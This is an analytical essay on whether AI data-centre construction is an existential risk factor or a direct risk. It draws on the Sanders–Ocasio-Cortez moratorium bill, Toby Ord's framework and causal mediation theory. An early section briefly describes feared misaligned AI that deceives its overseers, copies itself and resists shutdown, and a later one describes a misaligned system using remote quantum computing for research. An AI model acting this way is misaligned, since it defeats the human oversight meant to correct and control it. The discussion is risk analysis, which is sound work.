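# The AI Compute Buildout as an Existential Risk Factor Rather Than a Direct Existential Risk

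## The dispute over data centres and human extinction

An AI data centre is a building, or a group of buildings on one site, that houses the chips companies use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems, along with the power supply, cooling and networking the chips need. Ordinary data centres, which serve websites and store files, have existed for decades. AI sites differ mainly in using more electricity and packing their equipment more densely. Companies are now building them quickly, and in the United States the construction has become a political issue. Most objections concern electricity bills, water, noise and air pollution. Some politicians and campaigners also connect data centres with human extinction, a much larger claim that depends on what the buildings are used for.

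### Training, running and the scale of construction

An AI model is a very large set of numbers that turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output, such as an answer. To train a model, a company's computers feed it enormous quantities of text, images or other data, compare its output with the output the company wanted, and adjust the numbers a little each time. Training the largest models keeps many thousands of chips busy for weeks or months. After training, the numbers stay fixed, and chips use them to work out a reply to each request. A single reply takes little computation, but a popular system produces so many that running models fills data centres too. The same chips can often do either job, and a data centre looks the same from the outside whichever one it is doing.

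In AI, *compute* means the computing power that trains and runs AI systems, and also the chips that supply it. The *compute buildout* is the construction and equipping of data centres, which increases the total supply of compute.

The Nation's *2028 Democratic Hopefuls Take on Data Centers* counts over 4,700 data centres in the United States, including those still under development, and cites a projection that they will use between 9.5 and 15.3 per cent of the country's electricity by 2030. A typical AI site uses as much electricity as 100,000 households, Daly (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*. According to *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, an opinion piece from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, a data centre Meta is building in Louisiana will use as much as 1.6 million homes.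 That would be about sixteen times as much as a typical AI site. Stargate, a $500 billion joint venture led by OpenAI, aims to build 10 gigawatts of AI infrastructure in the United States by 2029, according to PC Gamer's *Senator Bernie Sanders announces bill to pause US data center construction*.

### Existential catastrophe and the two routes to it

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or another permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Axios reports in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* that Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment research at OpenAI who has since joined its board, expects humans would "permanently lose control" of a superintelligence (an AI system more capable than any human) if developers built one without more robust ways of aligning it. If some people survived but could never again decide their own future, that would be an existential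 catastrophe. The term doesn't cover a blackout, a depression or a regional disaster from which humanity could recover, however many people it hurt.

Axios lists several paths to catastrophe that AI researchers fear: people turning powerful AI into a weapon, autonomous systems escaping human control, and AI improving AI faster than anyone can understand or contain. The third could produce systems too capable for their creators to control, so the list reduces to two routes, misuse and loss of control. The second route involves a *misaligned system*, an AI system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Researchers worry, for example, about a system autonomous enough to deceive its overseers, copy itself and resist being shut down. Sen. Bernie Sanders makes the same point in *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, from his Senate office, when he recalls HAL,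 the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* that rebels against the crew of its spaceship.

The other route is a *misused system*, which does what a user wants when that user intends serious harm. The fear is that someone will design a biological weapon with an AI system's help. Misuse already happens on a smaller scale, for example when people use AI tools to make sexually explicit fake images of women and children. In such cases the system obeys its user, and a system that obeyed perfectly would be easier to misuse.

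Several well-known people have estimated the danger from AI, though none of their estimates is about data centres. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize winner whose research helped to found modern AI, has estimated a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI causes human extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, puts the odds at over 10 per cent within the next decade. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 per cent. These figures are not directly comparable, because Hubinger's covers only the next decade, Hinton's has no time limit in Axios's account, and Amodei's may cover outcomes short of extinction. They are also personal judgements about an unprecedented technology, and Axios notes that people in AI laboratories can use 10 per cent as shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

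### The moratorium bill

In December 2025 Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, called for a halt to AI data centre construction. On 25 March 2026 he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democrat from New York, announced a bill to impose one. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes the moratorium as "a reasonable pause to the development of AI to ensure the safety of humanity".

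The US Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* opens with two lists of findings. One list contains ten warnings. Six concern machines replacing human work, and another concerns surveillance. Only one, Hinton's "10 to 20 percent chance" that AI will "wipe us out", gives odds of extinction. Only one is about a data centre, the Meta site in Louisiana, and it covers only the site's size and the electricity it will use. The other list contains six calls to regulate or pause AI development, none of which is for a halt to data centre construction. They include the open letter of March 2023 that asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and a later call from Hinton, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and others for a prohibition on developing superintelligence.

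The object that the bill freezes is nevertheless the building. It defines an AI data centre as the buildings, equipment and other stationary items, down to the server racks, on a single site or on connected sites under common ownership or control. Such a site falls under the bill if its owner uses it to develop or operate AI models "at scale", an expression that the text leaves undefined. It also falls under the bill, whatever its use, if it meets two physical tests:

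- its maximum rated capacity or peak load is over 20 megawatts; and
- its design allows for 20 kilowatts or more to a single server rack, or for liquid cooling of the hardware.

The physical tests would cover a weather-forecasting supercomputer that was large and dense enough, even if it never ran a chatbot. The power threshold is also low by the standards of current projects, since Stargate's planned 10 gigawatts is 500 times as much.

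From the day of enactment, nobody could begin or continue to build or upgrade a site of this kind. Existing sites could keep running, and the bill does not limit which models companies train in them. The freeze would last until Congress expressly ended it through one or more laws that met certain conditions. Those laws would have to provide for federal review and approval of AI products before release, to ensure that they are safe and effective and do not threaten, among other things, "the future of humanity". They would also have to spread AI's economic gains to workers and prevent job displacement. Finally, they would have to ensure that any data centre built or upgraded afterwards has the consent of affected communities, creates union jobs, receives no government subsidy, and does not raise consumers' electricity bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment.

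The bill would also ban exports of computing hardware for AI use to countries without comparable laws. Sanders's office presents the export ban as a way to stop a race to be "the first to build an AI that destroys the planet".

Only the review of AI products therefore addresses humanity's future. The conditions on the buildings themselves cover money, land, climate, consent and labour, and the reporting rules have a similar focus. Every quarter, the Secretary of Energy would have to report each site's water and energy use, emissions, wastewater, cooling chemicals, noise, wages and jobs, along with its finances and any agreements over land or utilities. The reports would not have to include how many chips a site holds or what models it trains, which is presumably the first information someone worried about extinction would want.

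This does not make the bill incoherent. Its sponsors say they want to slow AI development to give democracy "a chance to catch up", and a freeze on construction might do that by limiting compute or by giving the industry a reason to accept safety legislation. In either case, the freeze would protect humanity through its effect on AI.

Most lawmakers in both parties rejected the idea of a moratorium in March, some arguing that China would move ahead. The bill has gained supporters since then, but neither chamber had passed it by mid-November. The Senate version went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation the day it was introduced. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on 24 June with nine cosponsors (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). LegiScan's *US HB9442* (2026) later listed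 fifteen sponsors, all Democrats, and recorded no action after the bill's referral to committee on the day it was introduced.

Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections of 3 November, after a campaign in which data centres were a major issue. On 17 November, a group of current and incoming House members gathered outside the Capitol to urge passage of a national moratorium, as the Times Republican reported in *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, had called for his own moratorium the week before, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, judge that the shape of the new majority's AI policy is still unclear. Unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce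 theirs in January 2027. The Senate has meanwhile passed a different bill, by 62 votes to 33, to make data centres above the same 20-megawatt mark pay more of the cost of expanding the grid, as TechRadar reported in *US AI data centers over 20MW could now cover more grid costs* (2026).

### What Sanders called an existential threat

The strongest public statement linking data centres to extinction comes from the day of the announcement. NOTUS's *Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez Want to Halt Data Center Production* opens by reporting that the two lawmakers are asking Congress to halt the spread of the data centres behind artificial intelligence, which Sanders called "literally an existential threat to the existence of the human ...". The word "which" could refer to the spread, to the data centres or to artificial intelligence, the nearest noun. A quick reading suggests the spread,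 but NOTUS does not give the sentence in which Sanders used the phrase.

Sanders's other remarks suggest that he attributes the existential risk to AI rather than to data centres. At the same news conference, he said that AI and robotics would affect "even our very survival as human beings on this planet", according to an Associated Press report carried by WTOP. In the announcement, as quoted at length by PC Gamer, he discusses data centres separately as an environmental problem, because AI's need for enormous computing power drives the expansion of sites that consume a great deal of energy and water. His opinion piece on the threat of AI makes the same distinction, discussing existential risk under AI, and electricity bills, scarce water and fossil fuels under data centres. *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*, published by his Senate office, also refers to "the existential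 risk posed by AI".

Sanders therefore most likely meant AI, or AI together with the data centres that make it possible. This is an inference from what he said elsewhere. Without a recording or transcript of the full sentence, his meaning on that occasion is unsettled, and it would be unfair to hold him to the claim that data centres could themselves exterminate humanity.

In the joint announcement, Ocasio-Cortez refers to "the existential harm AI poses to our society" just after listing government surveillance, sexual deepfakes and higher electricity bills. Here "existential" seems to mean grave harm to a way of life, which need not involve extinction. Sanders's summary of the bill says AI products threaten "the future of humanity". The summary her office issued in June says instead that they threaten "long-term economic and social stability", although the US House of Representatives' *Artificial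 Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) keeps "the future of humanity".

A person can support the freeze without believing in the extinction risk. In *Bernie and AOC Are Taking On AI*, the technology critic Paris Marx (2026) calls a moratorium essential because of what data centres do to the places around them, and dismisses the existential warnings as exaggerations that Sanders has picked up from the industry. A person can also accept Hinton's estimate and still doubt the freeze, because his 10 to 20 per cent is the risk from AI as a whole, not the amount by which that risk would fall if a particular data centre, or every planned one, went unbuilt.

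The phrase "existential threat" can thus express two different causal claims about data centres. The first is that the sites could cause the catastrophe themselves, through their physical effects. The second is that they are a risk factor, the term for something whose increase raises the total probability of existential catastrophe, and that the catastrophe itself would come from the AI systems inside. Evidence for one claim may not support the other, so anyone assessing the charge against data centres has to ask which one is meant.

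## What makes something a risk factor and not a direct risk

Toby Ord, a moral philosopher at Oxford, set out the usual vocabulary for distinguishing direct risks from risk factors in *The Precipice* (2020). In an interview that Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020) published as *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, he uses "existential risk" for a threat, such as an asteroid or a supervolcano, where "that thing itself" could destroy humanity or its long-term potential. However, *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) points out that people use "risk" both for the cause of an unwanted event and for the event's probability, so "existential risk" can mean either the asteroid or the chance that humanity comes to a bad end. *Direct risk* is a less ambiguous name for a hazard that could itself bring about the catastrophe.

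A risk factor can raise the probability of catastrophe by any route. Its opposite, a *security factor*, lowers that probability. *Existential risk factor*, an encyclopaedia entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, defines both terms similarly. *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, a set of reading notes, quotes several of Toby Ord's examples. His risk factors include global economic stagnation, environmental collapse and a breakdown in the international order. He adds that even the threat of these may count, because it could create discord or panic. His security factors include peace between great powers and strong institutions for avoiding existential risk.

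### Measuring a factor's contribution

Ord measures a risk factor with a thought experiment. Take the world as it is, imagine pressing a button that removes the factor for the next hundred years, and estimate how far the total risk would fall. In symbols, where X is an existential catastrophe during that period and f is the factor:

contribution of f = Pr(X | f at its present level) − Pr(X | f at its minimum)

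Pr(X | …) means the probability of X under the condition after the bar.

Ord's main example is war between great powers, on the scale of the two world wars. He put the total existential risk over the next century at about one in six, and guessed that a guarantee against great-power war would remove about a tenth of it, because countries would cooperate more and build fewer weapons. That would lower the total by about 1.7 percentage points, from roughly 16.7 to 15 per cent. Great-power war therefore contributes much more risk than asteroids, which Ord puts far below one per cent, even though he doesn't class the war itself as an existential risk. He considers the comparison legitimate because a percentage point of risk is the same quantity whether it comes from a hazard or from a factor.

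He put the direct risk from climate change at about one in a thousand over the century. He knew of no mechanism by which warming could plausibly cause extinction or an irrevocable collapse of civilisation, and substantial areas stayed habitable in the models he looked at, which went up to about 20 degrees of warming. Most of his estimate was therefore for mechanisms that nobody has thought of. He put the risk from climate change as a risk factor at between 0.1 and 1 per cent, mainly because it strains relations between countries and uses up their capacity to solve other problems.

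These are one person's rough judgements. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's warning that the numbers in the book should "show the right order of magnitude" and no more, and the reading notes raise the question of how anyone can estimate causal effects with little or no historical precedent. The estimates also date from 2020, and in *The Precipice revisited*, Ord (2024) judged that the risk from climate change was falling and that the risk of nuclear war had risen since Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

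Contributions measured this way overlap, and Ord warns that they need not add up to the total risk. Suppose a world faces a 12 per cent risk of catastrophe, and that hostility between great powers and poor security at laboratories that study dangerous viruses both contribute to it.

| Factors present | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Hostility and poor security | 12% |
| Poor security only | 4% |
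| Hostility only | 5% |
| Neither | 2% |

Ending the hostility would lower the risk from 12 to 4 per cent, so hostility contributes 8 percentage points. Securing the laboratories would lower it from 12 to 5 per cent, so poor security contributes 7. Together these make 15 points, which is more than the whole risk, but doing both would remove only 10 because some catastrophes need both factors and the sum counts them twice. For example, a hostile state might use a virus stolen from a badly guarded laboratory. Once the hostility has ended, securing the laboratories would remove only 2 points instead of 7.

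Individual contributions to a risk can also add up to less than the total. If two countries hold identical arsenals, and either arsenal alone would carry the full risk, dismantling one leaves the risk unchanged. Each arsenal's measured contribution is then zero, although dismantling both would remove the risk. Similarly, one data centre among thousands could contribute almost nothing while the whole buildout contributed substantially, so it matters whether a critic means a single data centre or the buildout.

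The size of a risk factor also depends on the size of the risks it acts on. Ord agreed with this rule when Arden Koehler, one of the interviewers, suggested it. In 2020 he estimated the risk over the century at about one in ten from AI that humans fail to align, one in thirty from engineered pandemics and one in ten thousand from natural pandemics. A factor that raised each risk by a tenth would add one percentage point through AI, a third of a point through engineered pandemics and a thousandth of a point through natural ones. On these figures, a factor can matter a great deal even if it changes AI risk by only a small proportion.

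The same arithmetic makes Ord doubtful about many stories in which one disaster leads to another. Two independent events that each have a one in a hundred chance will coincide only one time in ten thousand. He imagines a one in twenty chance that warming becomes extreme and multiplies some other risk tenfold. If the other risk were natural pandemics, this would add less than a two-hundredth of a percentage point. Such a combination matters only if the events are strongly correlated or the second risk is already large. Ord adds that researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge consider climate change a much bigger existential risk than he does, largely because of its indirect effects.

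Ord also calls the idea of risk factors "a dangerous observation". Almost everything that people already value, such as education, might lower existential risk a little, so anyone can describe the work they wanted to do anyway as work on human survival. He fears that people would then move away from neglected, specific problems towards causes that already have plenty of support. He thinks people who study existential risk become too insular without the concept, but that using it may make their efforts too diffuse. In the dispute over data centres, for example, someone who opposes a site because of its noise or its effect on electricity bills can easily add extinction risk to their objections. Asking how a proposed factor would change existential risk, and at least roughly by how much, guards against this.

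### Three meanings of "direct"

Ord's phrase "that thing itself" allows at least three readings of "direct", and a data centre fits some of them better than others.

On the strictest reading, a direct cause is the *proximate cause*, the last link in the chain before the harm. Hardly any of the risks Ord lists would qualify. A large asteroid would kill most of its victims through famine, because the dust it threw into the atmosphere would dim the sun and ruin harvests. Extreme climate change would kill through famine, heat or disease. This reading rules out data centres as a direct risk, but it also rules out asteroids, so it is too strict to be useful.

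A cause may instead be direct because it needs no other hazard to do its harm. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines a risk source as an element that can give rise to risk "alone or in combination", and on this reading only a source that can act alone is direct. An asteroid can act alone. Climate change can too in the scenarios behind Ord's one-in-a-thousand estimate, where warming itself ends civilisation, but not where it only leaves governments too strained to deal with an engineered pandemic. A data centre used for weather forecasts is not a direct existential hazard, unless its emissions or other physical effects could make it one. The extinction scenarios also require a misaligned or misused AI system.

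A data centre that runs a dangerous system could run a harmless one instead, and the dangerous system could run in another data centre. Treating the data centre and the system as separate lets a critic ask how changing one would affect the other. It is also reasonable to call the system part of the data centre, since it runs on the chips inside, but that usage hides the distinction the critic needs.

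On another reading, a cause is direct if it can lead to harm without any further choice by an agent. An asteroid can strike without anyone deciding anything. Past emissions also keep affecting the climate whatever anyone chooses next, although the indirect dangers of climate change depend heavily on what political leaders do. After a data centre opens, a company still has to decide what to train or run there, and misuse requires a user who intends harm. Misalignment is harder to classify. No person chooses the harm, so the answer depends partly on whether the AI system itself counts as an agent.

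Ord's list favours the reading on which a direct risk needs no other hazard. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) reports that his sources of existential risk include nuclear weapons and biotechnology, although in most such scenarios a person has to launch the missile or release the virus. The need for a further choice evidently doesn't disqualify them. He also doesn't exclude asteroids, even though dust would cause most of the deaths. Here, "direct" therefore means "needing no other hazard", and the other two readings are named separately where they matter.

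### Two objections to the distinction

Someone deciding where to spend money or effort may find the distinction between risk factors and direct risks unhelpful. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves defines an existential risk as a risk of an existential catastrophe, and so by its outcome. If only the outcome matters, a percentage point of risk is equally bad whether it arises directly or indirectly. Asking how much existential risk comes "from climate change" would then mean asking how likely we are to end up in a world where climate change is recognised as the main cause of the catastrophe. But someone choosing what to do needs to know how much a given action on climate change would alter the total risk. The narrower question can even mislead them, because a climate policy might lower the risk from warming and still raise the total, for example by making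 societies poorer and less able to cope with other dangers.

The distinction between a risk factor and a direct risk matters little for setting priorities, and Ord's measure already compares both on one scale. But it matters for claims about how the harm would happen, because different routes require different evidence. Evidence that a data centre could end civilisation through its physical effects would come from engineering and climate science, while evidence that it could do so through a misaligned AI system would come from research on how such systems behave and how more compute changes them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* recommends mapping the causal pathways to each harm partly because different pathways also call for different measures. If the danger runs through AI systems, lawmakers can regulate the systems and leave the buildings alone,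 which they couldn't do if the buildings were dangerous in themselves.

A different objection comes from a commenter in *On the difference between x-risks and x-risk factors*, an online discussion, who doubts that the two categories can be kept apart at all. Suppose that great-power war, Y, is a risk factor for existential catastrophe, X, because the catastrophe is more likely if there is a war:

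Pr(X | Y) > Pr(X)

By the definition of conditional probability, this is the same as saying that X and Y occur together more often than they would if they were independent:

Pr(X and Y) > Pr(X) × Pr(Y)

That statement is symmetric in X and Y, so Pr(Y | X) > Pr(Y) must also hold. Suppose that of a hundred equally likely futures, thirty contain a great-power war, ten contain an existential catastrophe, and six contain both. The probability of catastrophe is 10 per cent overall and 20 per cent given a war. The probability of war is 30 per cent overall and 60 per cent given a catastrophe. Given either one, the probability of the other doubles, so we can't tell from these numbers which is the factor and which is the result.

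The reply in the same discussion is that the difficulty lies in defining causation and has little to do with existential risk. Pushing a sofa makes it move, but Newton's equation F = ma does not show which causes which. The reply uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's definition, on which Y causes X if changing Y would change X. Preventing great-power wars would plausibly prevent some catastrophes, but preventing a catastrophe that would have followed a war would not prevent the war. Pearl writes such a change as do(Y), meaning that someone sets Y rather than just observing it. Ord's button is a change of this kind, so the conditions in his measure should describe what would happen if someone set the factor at each level.

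Climate change shows why the difference between setting a factor and observing it matters. Ord explains that part of the recent fall in estimated risk was causal, because policies cut emissions. Another part came from evidence that temperatures respond less strongly to emissions than scientists had feared. That evidence lowered the estimate without making the planet safer, since the sensitivity had been lower all along.

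The AI compute buildout is a risk factor only if it changes the probability of an existential catastrophe. Faster construction could be a warning sign without doing so. Investors pay for data centres partly because they expect AI to become much more powerful, so news that construction is speeding up is a reason to expect powerful AI sooner, even if the extra data centres had no effect on when it arrives.

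The commenter also argues, rightly, that many things belong in both categories. Ord gives climate change one figure as a direct risk and another as a risk factor, and Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen note that some scholars regard threats to the spread of reliable information as both multipliers of other risks and an existential risk in their own right. The commenter imagines a pandemic that kills much of humanity, followed by a war that destroys what remains of civilisation. People usually call pandemics risks and wars risk factors, but here the war is the direct cause. This is less of a problem if the labels apply to routes to catastrophe instead of to things like pandemics and wars. In this example, the pandemic is a risk factor because it leaves people vulnerable to war, but a worse pandemic might destroy civilisation by itself.

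Pearl's idea does not fully support the defence, though, because the button test alone cannot tell a direct risk from a risk factor. Pressing a button that removed every dangerous asteroid, a direct risk, would also lower the total risk. The test establishes only that something is a cause. Whether the cause is direct depends on whether it would still be dangerous without the other hazards, which is the kind of question that the theory of mediation makes precise. The reply in the forum discussion is also looser than it needs to be in treating "factor" as relative to the problem one is working on, so that great-power conflict is an external factor to someone who works on biological threats. People do use the word that way, but it doesn't follow that whether a virus needs a war to destroy humanity depends on who is studying it.

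### Quantum computers as a precedent

Quantum computers received this kind of analysis before data centres did. Schiffer (2022), in *Quantum computers as an amplifier for existential risk*, built on Ord's work to examine quantum computers with more than 1,000 error-corrected qubits (the basic units of quantum information), which did not yet exist. Such machines would use quantum-mechanical effects to solve certain problems that ordinary computers cannot. Schiffer concentrated on the simulation of molecules and materials. The number of quantities an ordinary computer has to track grows exponentially with the size of the molecule, but a quantum computer could in principle simulate it efficiently and so replace many slow and costly laboratory experiments.

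Schiffer argues that humanity already fails to control its most dangerous technologies, so a machine that speeds up research in every field would raise the risk unless governance also improved. He describes two more specific routes. Simulation might make it easier to find out how to make a virus more contagious or lethal, and more people might then attempt it. Or a misaligned AI system with access to a quantum computer over the internet might do research that now requires people working in a laboratory. He presents both as hypothetical and quantifies neither. In both scenarios, the machine would make another hazard more likely or more severe without doing harm on its own, so "amplifier" is a fair word for it.

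Schiffer counts a serious harm as a risk factor only if it could plausibly lead to existential catastrophe. A large quantum computer, for example, could break much of the encryption that protects online banking and email, which is probably the best-known worry about the technology. He sets this worry aside because other forms of encryption appear to resist such attacks, which he thinks makes a significant effect on existential risk unlikely.

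Schiffer also notes that the same simulations could help scientists develop vaccines and find catalysts that remove carbon dioxide from the air, and that virtual experiments on viruses cannot leak from a laboratory. He argues that existential risks should still count for much more than benefits because humanity gets no second attempt. That is a good reason to put existential risk ahead of cheaper materials or faster drug development, but a weak reason to discount a vaccine that might prevent an existential catastrophe, because going without the vaccine could also lead to an irreversible loss. His paper therefore leaves open whether quantum computers would raise the total risk, although it makes a stronger case that there is a way they could amplify it.

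Quantum computers are an imperfect comparison for data centres, because people could engineer a pandemic without a quantum computer, but no AI system can run without compute. Compute as such is a precondition of AI risk, so "amplifier" is too weak a word for it. The word fits the buildout better, because the buildout adds to a large existing stock of compute.

### The claim about the buildout

To class the compute buildout as a risk factor is to assert that an existential catastrophe is more likely if companies go on building data centres as they plan than it would be if something stopped them. Let B stand for the amount of new construction, and let everyone else react as they would in each case. The claim is then:

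Pr(X | do(B = as planned)) > Pr(X | do(B = none))

Both sides of the comparison need to cover the same period, such as the next hundred years. "None" means no further construction, with existing sites still running, which is roughly what the moratorium bill would impose inside the United States. A world without any data centres would be a much more drastic comparison. A partial slowdown would need its own estimate, since halving construction would not necessarily halve the added risk.

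The inequality concerns the buildout's net effect on existential risk. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen trace paths from present-day AI to nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers, but they say they are not trying to weigh these against AI's benefits for human survival. Such paths are evidence that the buildout is a risk factor but don't prove it, because the same compute might also support research that makes AI or the world safer. The inequality would hold whether the difference in risk were one in a million or one in ten.

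Something can be both a risk factor and a direct risk, since a risk factor can raise the probability of existential catastrophe by any route, including one that needs no other hazard. Calling the buildout a risk factor *rather than* a direct risk therefore adds the claim that the sites could not cause an existential catastrophe without some further hazard, such as a misaligned or misused system. One credible account of how their physical effects alone could do so would refute this added claim, but not the claim that the buildout raises the probability of existential catastrophe.

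## Causes that work through something else

A cause that does its harm only through something else is still a cause. Someone who poisons a reservoir is responsible for the deaths of the people who drink the water. People hesitate to call something a cause when the chain is long, especially when another person's decision falls in the middle of it. The chain from a new data centre to an AI catastrophe includes a company's decision to train a model, the model's behaviour and perhaps a user's intentions. The theory of mediation, the part of causal inference that deals with intermediate steps, distinguishes how much difference a cause makes from the route by which it acts.

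### Total, direct and indirect effects

A *mediator* is a variable through which a cause produces its effect. For the compute buildout, the mediator is the AI systems that the compute trains and runs. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013), which dates from 2001, gives the example of a birth-control pill suspected of causing blood clots. Pregnancy also causes clots, and the pill prevents pregnancy. The pill could therefore reduce clots overall among women who would otherwise often be pregnant, even if it makes clots more likely in any woman whose pregnancy status stays the same. The overall effect varies with marriage patterns and anything else that influences pregnancy, while the pill's direct effect on the blood is a stable biological relationship.

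The *total effect* is the change in the outcome when someone changes the cause and lets everything downstream respond. Let X again be an existential catastrophe, and let B, the amount of new construction, be either fast or slow:

total effect = Pr(X | do(B = fast)) − Pr(X | do(B = slow))

The *controlled direct effect* is the change that remains when someone also holds the mediator, M, at a chosen value m:

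controlled direct effect at m = Pr(X | do(B = fast, M = m)) − Pr(X | do(B = slow, M = m))

The epidemiologist James Robins was already making comparisons of this kind in 1986, according to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015).

An indirect effect is harder to define, because holding a variable fixed cannot shut off the direct route and leave only the indirect one. Pearl's solution is to imagine a world where construction stays slow but the AI systems are the ones that fast construction would have produced. The *indirect effect* is the difference between the risk in that world and the risk in the ordinary slow-construction world.

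Which effect matters depends on the decision. In another of Pearl's examples, a drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin alters how well the drug works. A health service deciding whether to prescribe the drug needs to know its total effect, given the aspirin that patients take. To advise patients about aspirin, it needs to know the drug's direct effect with and without aspirin. Courts hearing discrimination cases look for a direct effect by asking whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of another race and everything else had been the same. A legislature considering a construction freeze needs to know the total effect, as the health service does when deciding whether to prescribe, while someone asking whether data centres are dangerous in themselves is asking a question closer to the court's.

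"Data centres do existential harm only through misaligned or misused systems" can now take a more exact form: the controlled direct effect is zero when no such system exists. In symbols:

Pr(X | do(B = fast, M = none)) = Pr(X | do(B = slow, M = none))

Both sides of the equation describe worlds without a misaligned or misused system. The total effect covers worlds where such systems may or may not appear, depending partly on how much companies build. The equation therefore doesn't limit the total effect, which could be large, small or negative.

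The equation is also a weaker claim than "only through" might suggest, because a controlled direct effect can depend on the value at which the mediator is held. Pearl imagines a patient for whom the drug works only in combination with aspirin. Similarly, extra data centres might make no difference in a world without a misaligned system but a considerable difference in a world that already had one, because that system would have more machines to run on. This effect is direct if M records only whether a misaligned system exists, but it passes through M if M also records how many copies are running and how fast.

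### An example with invented figures

Suppose that the probability of existential catastrophe over some period is

c × q + d

where c is the chance that someone develops dangerously capable AI, q is the chance that it is then catastrophically misaligned or misused, and d is the risk that data centres contribute to by other routes. Adding the two terms assumes that the routes never coincide, which matters little when both are small. All the figures below are invented for the sake of the arithmetic, and none is an estimate.

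| | Fast buildout | Slow buildout | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| d | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Risk if q = 0.1 | 0.051 | 0.0305 | 0.0205 |
| Risk if q = 0 | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |

With q at 0.1, the total effect of the fast buildout is 2.05 percentage points of added risk. Setting q to zero removes every catastrophically misaligned or misused system, however capable AI becomes, and leaves a controlled direct effect of 0.05 points, 1/41 of the total. In Pearl's mismatched world, which combines slow construction with the AI that fast construction would have produced, the risk is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.0005 = 0.0505. Subtracting the slow buildout's risk of 0.0305 gives an indirect effect of 2 percentage points.

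In this example, data centres have a small effect by other routes. If d were the same at both speeds, the controlled direct effect would be zero, but the total effect would still be 2 points. Building more data centres would then add risk even though they would be harmless without dangerous AI systems.

The difference between the two speeds is 0.2 × q + 0.0005, so it depends heavily on q. Someone who thinks q is one in a thousand would calculate a total effect of only 0.07 percentage points, most of it by other routes. Two people who agree about every causal pathway but not about q can therefore disagree widely about how much the buildout matters. The example assumes that q is the same at both speeds. If slower construction somehow pushed q above about 0.17, the slow buildout would be more dangerous.

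### The case for demoting remote causes

Ordinary speech is more selective than these formulas. A fire needs oxygen and fuel as well as a match, but naming oxygen as the cause would be of little use in a fire investigation. Under the most common legal test, a defendant's act caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. By itself, this test counts far too many things as causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* points out that England's defeat of the Spanish Armada probably required oxygen in the air, timber in Scotland and Henry VIII's obesity. An AI catastrophe would likewise require electricity, silicon and several centuries of mathematics, as well as compute.

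The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré proposed that only two sorts of necessary condition count as causes: free, informed and voluntary human acts, and abnormal coincidences. They treat all other necessary conditions as background. When an act or coincidence of this sort comes between an earlier act and the harm, it breaks the causal chain, and the earlier act becomes a background condition too. The encyclopaedia gives the example of a man who lights the fuse of a bomb beside a prison wall, expecting the blast to kill a guard on the other side. The fuse goes out, a passing stranger relights it for the pleasure of seeing an explosion, and the guard dies. Under the usual rules of intervening causes, the man who planted the bomb did not legally cause the death.

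Another person's act has this power in law only under several conditions. The person must act later than the defendant, make a significant difference to the harm, and have a motive the defendant did not supply. The person must also be a responsible agent, and the act must be voluntary, uncoerced and highly culpable, which usually means intentional. Someone who used an AI system to design a lethal virus could meet all these conditions. The companies that built the data centre and trained the model would then have supplied the background to that person's crime.

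Many people share the intuition behind this rule. *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain* reports four studies in which participants judged cases where one person instructs another to carry out a fatal act. Participants tended to rate the person who carried it out as more of a cause than the person who gave the instruction, even though the death would not have happened unless both had acted. If the researchers are right, the feeling that "the AI did it, not the data centre" may partly reflect a general habit of blaming whoever is closest to the harm, and would be poor evidence that the earlier cause made less difference.

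Philosophers of science also rank causes in ways that do not depend on blame. A causal relationship is *stable* to the extent that it holds when background conditions change. The relationship between compute and catastrophe is not very stable, since reliable alignment and strict control of access would weaken it, and in the invented example it almost vanishes when q is zero. A cause is *specific* if it has few effects besides the one in question, or if fine adjustments to it produce correspondingly fine adjustments in the effect. Compute is not very specific in either sense, since the same chips support drug research, film recommendations and weather forecasts, and cutting their number by a tenth would not remove the most dangerous tenth of what they do.

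Low stability and specificity are good reasons to look for a better place to intervene, perhaps in the AI systems themselves, but weaker reasons to deny that compute is a cause. An unstable causal relationship is still real while the conditions it depends on last. Smoking is an unspecific cause because it contributes to many diseases, and this makes it a more attractive target for intervention, since nearly all its effects are bad. Reducing compute would sacrifice more benefits, but that does not affect whether compute is a cause.

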